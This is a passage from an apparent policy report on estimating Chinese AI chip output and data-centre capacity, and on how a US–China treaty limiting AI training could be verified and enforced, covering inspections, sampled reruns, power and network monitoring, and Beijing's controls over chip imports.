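For Chinese-made chips, analysts estimate what the factories could have produced. A chip maker starts with wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory prints processors, and some of those processors don't work. The share that do is the yield. A packaging plant then joins the working processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Output is the smallest of three numbers:

- wafers × processors per wafer × yield ÷ processors per chip
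- packaging capacity
- memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip

Epoch AI thinks memory is the limit for Huawei in 2026. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million foreign memory stacks before the American controls of December 2024, and the researchers assume that Huawei got 80 percent of them. It used some for about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with 4 stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 8. If a fifth of chips fail in packaging, the sums are:

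13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks received

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks used

(10.4 million − 7.6 million) ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 more Ascend 910Cs

Memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT, can supply enough memory for about 240,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs, and newly smuggled memory is enough for about 80,000 more. Huawei also planned 750,000 of a cheaper model, the 950PR, which avoids the bottleneck by using slower memory. The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

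The processor side of the formula is harder to estimate because SMIC does not publish its output or yields for these chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calls the yields poor and notes that smaller phone processors are better business for SMIC. In an example from Epoch AI's report, a 70 percent yield on a phone processor implies a 12 percent yield on a chip six times the size. At the same rate of defects, about 35 percent of the processors made for the Ascend 950 would work. A wafer holds roughly 140 of them and each chip needs two, so a wafer would yield about 25 chips. The 1.07 million 950s in the estimate would then take about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month, and twice as many at half the yield. The researchers assume that processors and packaging will both keep pace with memory, so their figure is too high if either falls short.

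Changing only the assumptions about memory moves the result about tenfold:

| Assumption for 2026 | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| It also makes the 950PR with slower memory | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| It also uses stockpiled and smuggled memory (central estimate) | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| As above, but without an allowance for delays at Chinese memory factories | 2.2 million | 1.2 million |

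The last row depends on assumptions about CXMT's production of high-bandwidth memory. CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for this memory at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI's researchers assume that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year, and they allow five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Those two assumptions cut the estimated number of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They are sensible, but no public record clearly shows that an analyst who left them out would be wrong.

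IDC's count gives a partial check on the 1.5 million figure. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, so it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach that total. That is possible, since production of the 950DT was due to start late in the year. For 2025, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both estimate about 800,000 chips, but Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for memory production, so the two estimates could share mistakes.

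Counts of Huawei's chips in H100-equivalents also depend on the conversion rate. These counts use each chip's advertised speed, which makes an Ascend 910C worth about 0.77 of an H100, but DeepSeek's engineers measured 0.6.

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese-made chips comes from the foreign parts inside them. When engineers took an Ascend 910C apart, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Researchers also estimated the amount of smuggled memory from the monthly accounts of two Samsung distributors. They treated unusual jumps in revenue as smuggling and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte, but they call the result highly speculative. The stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026, and as Huawei moves to Chinese memory, outsiders will learn less about its output from foreign records.

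Some Chinese records will replace them. CXMT listed its shares in July 2026, and ChinaTalk expects the prospectuses of other chip companies to reveal more about their sales. Huawei is not listed, but memory limits how many Ascends it can make, so CXMT's accounts may become one of the best public clues to the total.

### Satellite images and power use

Outsiders can separately check the number of chips by finding data centres. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph.

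Koopmanschap and Barten explain why this works above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s use. At that size operators usually install rows of cooling towers, which are uneconomic for sites much smaller than 5 to 10 megawatts. The data centre might cover only 2,000 square metres, and just 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building is a strong clue. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the long, boxy air-cooled chillers also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

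In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail.

Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller data centres. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most businesses, but so do refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to examine individually, although the estimate probably misses some in China. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, among millions of other commercial customers with similar loads. Foreigners would also need to get the records from Chinese utilities.

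Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how analysts used satellite images to track a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They dated the start of work to October 2023, when machines began clearing land. They judged the first building to be running by June 2025 because its cooling fans appeared as coloured smears, which happens when a satellite records a spinning fan in one colour after another. In March 2026 they did not yet count another building as fully running because a crane still stood over it. By May, fans were spinning and cars were parked there. In August, with three buildings running, they estimated the campus at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

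Analysts work out a site's power from the cooling shown in the images. To convert that power into computing, they need to know which chips are inside, and that information usually comes from company announcements or the press. The type of chip makes a large difference, as two other Chinese sites show. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes one that also runs on Ascends, and its *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes one that runs on Nvidia's weak H20.

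| Site | Power for computers | Chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 megawatts | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 4,800 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 megawatts | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 5,600 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 megawatts | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 1,900 |

Horinger and Zhangbei use almost the same power, but Horinger has two and a half times the computing capacity, so an analyst who confused their chips would badly misjudge either site. The last column also shows that satellites can reveal smaller amounts of computing in China than the usual rule suggests. A site draws 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100s, but with only about 5,000 H100-equivalents of Ascends. This advantage for observers will shrink as Chinese chips become more efficient.

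Even at a well-documented site, outsiders can't be sure who uses the chips or what for. ByteDance only "possibly" owns and uses the chips at Ulanqab. VNET, which runs the campus, has described it as handling training work, and the chips there could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. But the cooling towers look the same whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

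By September 2026, Epoch AI's list of data centres covered 86 sites and 44 percent of global AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. Koopmanschap and Barten's earlier figure, 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, came from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 sites, all in the United States. That lower figure mostly reflected how much work the researchers had done by then.

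Coverage of China is still thinner. The three campuses above hold 236,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of ChinaTalk's April estimate for chips inside China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated Epoch AI's Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned data centres because there was too little information. Researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, news report or social media post before they look for it in satellite images. American sites tend to have more public documentation, including building and gas-turbine permits.

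### What developers publish about training

DeepSeek's December 2024 disclosure of the chip type and chip-hours behind V3 was unusually complete, but it covered only the final training run. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, suggests that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a model's total computing, including experiments and later training.

Chinese developers' 2026 releases have been patchier. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips and over 35 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it uses only about 48 billion of them on average for each token. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

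6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

Meituan did not disclose which chips it used, how long the run took, or how efficiently the chips worked. Cunningham inferred that they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar, because Meituan said they had less memory than an H800. On Cunningham's assumptions, the run took about 33 days, but it could have taken nearly two months if the chips spent more time idle or restarting.

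An inspector could not tell from these figures whether Meituan had broken a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the rule of thumb gives an estimate almost exactly at that limit and leaves out some of the work, such as communication between chips. With DeepSeek's chip-hours, the inspector would at least have been uncertain only about how fast the chips ran.

Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, published less about how it trained Kimi K3. It disclosed that the model uses 104 billion parameters at a time, but not how much text the model was trained on. If Moonshot also used 35 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Cunningham's figure is 2.4 × 10²⁵). Twice as much text would double the estimate.

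DeepSeek said its V4 was optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used some of them in training, but neither DeepSeek nor Huawei made clear whether that included the expensive first stage. According to a leaked transcript of a July meeting with investors, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 chips. Cunningham concludes that these could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its later training, and that the evidence does not show where V4's first stage took place.

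Politics in both countries gives Chinese developers reasons to be selective about which chips they disclose. A laboratory can win favour at home by announcing that it used Ascend chips, and it has good reason not to disclose Nvidia chips that Washington never allowed into China.

American developers are no more open about their training runs. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its 2023 technical report. Outsiders have to estimate the computing of leading American developers too, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does for OpenAI and four others. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say.

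Outsiders can count American chips more easily than Chinese ones, because public companies sell the chips and own most of the data centres. Chinese models are sometimes easier to assess than American ones, because laboratories that publish a model's weights also reveal its size, one of the two numbers needed for the rule of thumb. Neither a chip count nor a model's size is enough on its own for an agreement that limits FLOP, since the chip count gives only the most a country could have trained and the size doesn't show how long the model was trained.

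### What governments know

The American and Chinese governments surely know more than the public does, but it is hard to tell how much more. The Federal Reserve's reliance on a private group's data suggests that at least some officials have nothing better to publish. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis later put the number at about 800,000. Huawei's continued use of processors it had obtained from TSMC may explain part of the gap, but an error of that size would matter greatly in a negotiation over how many chips each side must declare.

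Criminal cases give the public its clearest view of what investigators find. After a single indictment, in which prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. To trace Ascend chips that change hands inside China, American officials must rely on spies, intercepted messages or people willing to talk.

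## Can compliance be checked without trusting the other side's chips?

An agreement that limits training needs evidence of how many chips there are and what they were used for. If the evidence of use came from the chips, the US would have to trust Huawei's hardware and China would have to trust Nvidia's. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that work regardless of who made the chips.

The fullest survey is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND. It covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. Inspectors would have to establish that declared work is what the developer says it is and follows the rules, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that no large data centre is hidden. The paper describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle do all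 of this alone.

| Layer | Evidence | Does it need the chip maker? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chip | Signed records that the chip makes of its own work | Yes | A maker could hide a backdoor, and attackers often find flaws |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between machines | Not between servers; probably yes for the fastest links between chips | Taps outside the servers miss much of the traffic |
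| Sensors, plus repeating some of the work | Power use and similar readings, and re-run samples | No, but inspectors must measure how the chip performs | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | No | A small, loyal group could keep a secret |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | No | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages, hacking | No | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

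The first layer would show the most about a chip's work. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could log every job and sign the log with the chip's private key. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's secrets. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of it.

The chip's maker normally decides which software counts as approved. The parties could give that power to an inspector by cancelling the maker's keys, but the silicon could still contain a backdoor, so inspectors would also have to take randomly chosen chips apart layer by layer and compare them with the maker's design.

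Ordinary flaws are a problem too. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion. They think separate devices may be the best way to monitor chips already in use.

### Repeating a sample of the declared work

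An inspector can check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it:

1. The developer logs the code, the data and the random numbers used, and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model.
2. The developer gives the inspector a hash of each entry. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the entry changes, so the developer cannot rewrite the log later.
3. The inspector picks segments of the run at random, and the developer supplies the matching entries.
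4. The inspector starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each segment, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Suppose that the developer has falsified a share f of the segments. One random pick misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, and n picks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

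If f is 1 percent and n is 300, this chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The total number of segments does not matter as long as it is much larger than n. Catching smaller frauds takes more samples, about 3,200 for a 96 percent chance if f is 0.1 percent.

These odds are good enough for most of the proposed treaty limits. To hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would have to falsify the records for about 8 percent of its year's work, and 300 samples would almost certainly expose it. Hiding a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would mean falsifying only 0.8 percent, and the same 300 samples would catch it about 91 percent of the time.

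The computing needed for the check depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3 percent of the original computing, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s. With ten times as many checkpoints, repeating 300 segments would take about one day, but the developer would need more storage.

The formula assumes that a falsified segment fails when the inspector repeats it, but a developer would try to make it pass. Baker and colleagues describe "gluing", in which a developer joins pieces of different runs and presents them as one. Only the joins are false, so random samples rarely hit them. Running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights, could find them. Inspectors could also require the developer to process the data in a random order that it did not choose,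 which defeats tricks that rely on arranging the data. That rule does not suit training in which the model generates its own data as it learns.

A developer could also pad a declared job with useless calculations, or declare the same job twice, to explain chip time spent on something forbidden. Repeating segments of the declared work would not reveal this, because the results would match. Inspectors would have to check the code for padding, which the paper describes as one of the harder problems.

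### Why different chips give different answers

The comparison in the last step is harder when the inspector and the developer use different chips. Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round after each step, and the order of the steps can change the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. An AI chip adds millions of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on its design and software.

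*EigenAI* (2026) reports that a model's outputs matched exactly every time on the same type of Nvidia chip, even on different machines, but never matched between an A100 and an H100. Those are two generations of one company's product, so there is no reason to expect outputs from an Nvidia chip and an Ascend to match more closely.

The inspector could use the other side's type of chip, but a backdoor might make that chip confirm false results. Baker and colleagues suggest running the chips in a building that the inspector controls and asking the developer to adapt some of the code to run on the inspector's own hardware as a cross-check.

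Another option is to imitate the chip in software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a program for ordinary processors that reproduced, to the last bit, how four types of Nvidia chip ran parts of a small language model. In the most demanding test, all 71 million values matched. For some of the chips' built-in functions, Cankaya recorded the output for every possible 32-bit input. This method requires a chip to experiment on but no help from its maker.

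Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips. Inspectors would have to repeat the measurements on Ascends, which the BIS exemption for testing already allows Americans to do. They would also need the exact model, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests each chip handled at once. Updating Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

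Checking a sample this way would take little computing power. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 typical exchanges with a large model would take about 30 server processors a day, including a tenfold allowance for imitating AI chips. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues thought that imitating the chips takes about 10,000 times the resources of using them, which would still be feasible for small samples.

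These results cover inference, the running of a finished model. Most proposed agreements would limit training, which includes extra calculations. Some software adds these up in whatever order they finish, so the results can vary between runs. Software that fixes the order exists, and Cankaya writes that leading developers already prefer it. DeepSeek has published such software, so at least one Chinese lab has its own reasons to make its work repeatable.

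Whole-number arithmetic may be a simpler solution because adding whole numbers does not require rounding, and Baker and colleagues recommend it for inference. In Cankaya's tests, however, only models compressed to whole numbers gave different answers on identical hardware. The software running those models converted the numbers back to decimals and added them in an unpredictable order.

If inspectors cannot reproduce results exactly, they have to tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that this will remain necessary wherever operators use several types of chip. Inspectors would run honest work on each type, measure how much the results normally differ, and investigate any larger differences. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), tiny differences can add up over a whole training run to a noticeably different model. Rerunning only short segments limits this drift because each one starts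 from the developer's own checkpoint.

A tolerance also leaves room to cheat. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate how much secret information an operator could hide in small variations in a model's answers. At 0.1 bits per token, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out

200,000 × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

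enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer. It matters more for keeping a secretly trained model inside a data centre than for catching the training itself, because a large hidden run uses chip time that small rounding differences cannot explain.

### Power meters and network taps

Rerunning the jobs a developer declared cannot reveal a job left out of the log. To find one, inspectors need their own estimate of how busy the chips were, which they can get from a power meter on any brand of chip.

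Converting power into FLOP is difficult because a chip's useful output can be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak, depending on the job and the engineers' skill. If inspectors assumed that a laboratory's chips ran at 40 percent of peak, but its engineers only managed 30 percent, the declared work would account for three-quarters of the chip time. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the unexplained quarter would be enough for three 10²⁵ FLOP runs a year, and inspectors could not tell whether the laboratory was inefficient or dishonest. Baker and colleagues suggest helping the laboratory become more efficient, perhaps in return for payment. Between the United States and China, one side would then be teaching the other to get more out of its chips.

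Inspectors could also look for patterns in power use, since training and inference draw power differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but the operators were not trying to disguise their work. The paper found no published figures for how often power readings alone raise a false alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies deliberate concealment, using supply-current measurements from an Nvidia H200 and recordings in which training is hidden inside declared inference.

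Network limits are less ambiguous. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, the group needs to send out only about one megabyte a second. Training a model across several groups requires exchanging updates for all its parameters. With 100 billion parameters at one byte each, a single exchange at that speed would take 28 hours, and training normally needs many thousands of exchanges. Developers could shrink the updates or send them less often, and Scher and Thiergart worry about progress in such methods.

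The slow links do not stop a group of chips from training a model on its own. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP but less than eight months to reach 10²⁴. The method therefore suits the looser limits, but the MIRI treaty would require smaller groups.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would monitor all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It would send the inspector a hash of everything that passes, while the operator keeps the data. The inspector could later pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. The gateway would also remove ways to hide secret messages, such as in unused packet fields or the exact timing of each packet.

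The device does not need a processor that both sides trust. Each government would supply some of the parts, and passive splitters in the optical cables would let each see what the other's parts were sending. Each random number would combine secret contributions from both sides, so that neither could choose it. This design avoids the fear behind the H20 dispute because the inspector would receive only a stream of hashes, which the operator could watch.

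The gateway is still a design. A software simulation of it handled 39 million bits per second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 billion. Specialised equipment already works at such speeds, though. The design depends on the building having no other outgoing channel, so someone has to search for hidden cables and radio transmitters. The gateway would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden run out without leaving evidence, but it would not stop the run itself.

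### Inspectors, staff and trade secrets

Much of this checking depends on inspectors being allowed into data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips, whether Nvidia's or Huawei's, and installing cameras to show that none leave. They could also check a building's plans for hidden rooms, as international nuclear inspectors do.

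Staff are another source of evidence that does not depend on the hardware. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, so a large secret project would need many people to stay silent. A government breaking the agreement would watch them closely, so Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees make regular visits to an office secured by the inspectors. If every visit lasted equally long, nobody could tell who had reported something. Rewards and an offer of asylum could also encourage people to speak. A project with a small, carefully chosen team might still escape detection, and automation is likely to reduce the number of people needed.

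Developers would mainly fear theft, because an inspector who repeats part of a training run needs the model, data and code, which are a laboratory's most valuable property. One solution is a small data centre guarded by both sides. The inspector would provide the chips and make sure they work correctly, while the developer's side would control the doors and cables and let out only a result such as "pass" or "fail". The United States and China could each guard the other's facility in this way, but they would first have to build the facilities.

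Both countries would also need to be able to trust the sensors and taps. Baker and colleagues propose simple, published designs that both countries could examine and perhaps develop together. Each side could take randomly chosen devices apart, and the devices would have no internet connection. A third country could also run the checks and might seem more neutral, but this would take longer to set up, and the third country would lack the two powers' intelligence services.

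### Checking limits on research

The MIRI draft treaty restricts research as well as computing, to slow algorithmic progress that would weaken any fixed limit on computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and software that reads a laboratory's code.

Research leaves a much smaller trace than training. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s, or about 13 Ascend 910Cs, are half the size of the smallest cluster that the MIRI treaty would register. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

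Some new training methods work in small experiments but fail at scale, so researchers have to test them on larger clusters, where the work is easier to detect. Inspectors could review all training on monitored clusters for methods that nobody had published before the agreement. A secret team might still discover a new method, but it could not use it on the largest clusters without showing it to inspectors. This check works with any brand of chip, but it requires both governments to declare their large clusters.

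Other proposals depend on shared suppliers. To enforce limits on chip research, Scher suggests working with the three main makers of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Two are American and the third belongs to a German company, so their records would not cover Chinese designers who use domestic software. Scher also suggests monitoring chip factories, including SMIC's, but Beijing would have to let inspectors in.

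Scher favours automated checks for laboratories that declare themselves. An AI system could review their code and flag forbidden experiments without showing the rest to a human inspector. The parties would have to be sure the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Inspectors could also station auditors inside a laboratory, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

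Scher considers secret data centres the hardest case. Today a hidden project needs skilled researchers as well as chips, and there are perhaps tens of thousands of such researchers worldwide to watch. Once AI systems can do the research, a hidden project will need only chips. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify these restrictions.

### How soon the checks could be ready

| Method | Estimated readiness |
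| --- | --- |
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Now, if governments allow access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Soon, with little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| Power monitoring | Now for spotting large sites; further work needed to identify AI jobs (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) |
| Network gateway | A demonstration device after a few months' work by a small team (Cankaya and colleagues) |
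| Secure processor added to existing chips | One design and its tests in under two years, then fitting to chips (Scher and Thiergart) |
| FLOP counter built into the chip | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years to spread widely (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) |

These estimates are for engineering work, and most assume that someone funds it. Baker and colleagues found that the specific problems they list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025. Even the higher total, $14.1 million, would buy fewer than 500 H100s.

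*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises the field for proposing mechanisms without asking whether engineers can build them. It rates 20 mechanisms and concludes that the ones most useful for checking a treaty are the least mature. It estimates that a FLOP counter would take five and a half to eight years to reach most chips, and by then chip-making may no longer be concentrated enough to install one everywhere.

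Supporters of verification share some of these doubts. Cankaya and Scher work at MIRI, which wants a treaty, so they have an interest in showing that one is workable, yet both describe large gaps. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined country could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed before then would have to rely mainly on inspectors, staff and spies. Those methods work equally well on both countries' chips, but inspections require each government to let the other into its most valuable data centres.

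## How could Beijing enforce an AI commitment at home, and how does Washington compare?

Inspectors could report that a data centre had broken an agreement, but only the host country's government could shut it down. Beijing would have to make Alibaba and DeepSeek comply, and Washington would have to make OpenAI and Anthropic comply. China's government already has several ways to decide who gets computing power, and it spent most of 2026 using one of them to keep out chips that its own companies badly wanted.

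### China's levers over compute

| Lever | Who holds it | How it works | Where officials have used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Import approval | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, with customs at the border | A company asks for a number of chips and gives its reasons | Nvidia's H200, 2026 |
| Rules for state-funded data centres | Central regulators | Projects with state money must use Chinese chips | Unfinished data centres, 2025 |
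| Informal instructions | Internet regulator (CAC) and other ministries | Officials tell companies what to buy or avoid, usually without publishing anything | Nvidia's H20, 2025 |
| Allocation of Chinese-made chips | Central officials, working through SMIC and Huawei | Officials influence whose orders come first | SMIC's output, 2025 |
| Data-centre and power approvals | Mostly provincial and local governments | Large projects need an energy review, and some get cheap power | Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, 2025 |
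| Model registration | CAC for public services, commerce ministry for transfers abroad | Companies register before they release or transfer a model | DeepSeek and MiniMax, October 2026 |

The rule on state-funded data centres comes closest to what an agreement would require, because it made companies remove equipment. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The rule does not apply to data centres funded entirely by private companies.

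Informal instructions also reach private companies. After the H20 notices, the *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. Such instructions can lapse without any announcement. A year later, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia product, for over $35 billion, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Either officials had changed their advice or the companies expected them to.

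Beijing's strongest means of enforcement with Chinese-made chips is deciding who gets them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC distributed its output and were giving priority to Huawei. The NDRC also leads a national computing network, launched in 2021. According to MERICS, a German research institute, the network aims to pool data-centre capacity across the country and schedule its use jointly. A laboratory denied Huawei's Ascend chips would have few alternatives while supply is short, but it would keep the chips it already had, and the threat will weaken as Chinese factories produce more.

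Beijing could use power approvals to find sites that foreigners cannot see. Under national rules from 2023, a project that uses more than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year needs an energy review, usually by provincial officials. That is an average of about 570 kilowatts, enough for roughly 570 H100s. Because Ascend chips use more power for the same work, a site full of them would reach the threshold at about 300 H100-equivalents. Satellite searches become unreliable below 10 megawatts, so the reviews should cover much smaller sites than outsiders can find. But a cluster of 300 H100-equivalents would reach the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 96 days, and an operator could split one site into several smaller projects.

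Registration with the CAC mainly serves China's content rules and applies to services offered to the public. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft of a recent rule on humanlike chatbots did not cover companies' in-house use. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without being subject to that kind of rule.

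Where the CAC's rules do apply, large companies obey quickly. The chatbot rule appeared in April 2026 and took effect on July 15. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen switched off their customised agents by that date, and Tencent had removed a similar feature in June despite protests from users who lost their chat histories, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Anyone with the app could see whether the companies had complied, but the public can't observe a training run this way.

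### The H200 as a test

In May 2026, five months after Washington announced that it would allow H200 sales, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had earned nothing from the chip in China and did not know whether Beijing would let any in. The NDRC, which must approve every purchase, was the obstacle, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

Beijing relented a little in July. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) adds that the companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. It quotes analysts who saw the easing as temporary relief for companies training frontier models, meant to give Chinese chip makers more time. Officials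 wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference, and might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total.

In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Ten thousand H200s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, so the purchases were useful, but they were a small part of what Washington had licensed. Officials steered buyers towards keeping most of the rest in Hong Kong.

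About 600,000 H200s were waiting there in November, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. In August, Nvidia reportedly had around 500,000 H200s in stock, built largely for Chinese customers. The two figures may not count the same chips, but neither is evidence that the approvals had cleared much of the backlog.

The 600,000 chips would have added about a third to the computing power inside China, which ChinaTalk estimates at 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The 600,000 chips together could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in any of the published proposals, in 48 days. Beijing kept them out while Chinese laboratories were short of chips, and an AI agreement would require a similar sacrifice.

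Black-market prices suggest that the restriction worked. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, a Reuters source said. That is over $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server, while the legal price of a comparable chip is nearer $31,000. Growing demand explains part of the rise, but Washington allowed approved companies to buy this chip, so much of the premium must come from Beijing's refusal. If H200s had been moving freely out of Hong Kong, the mainland price should have fallen towards the price there. Three people did tell Reuters that small quantities were arriving through intermediaries, and a premium of some $70,000 per chip gives smugglers a strong incentive.

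Restricting the H200 was easier than enforcing a limit on training would be. The chips came from one foreign seller, officials could stop them at the border, and Huawei and other Chinese chip makers gained from their absence. A cap on training would apply to work done inside China, and it is hard to think of a large Chinese technology company that would gain from it.

### What the October 2026 draft would let Beijing stop

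China also controls technology exports. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies would need a licence to export a restricted technology.

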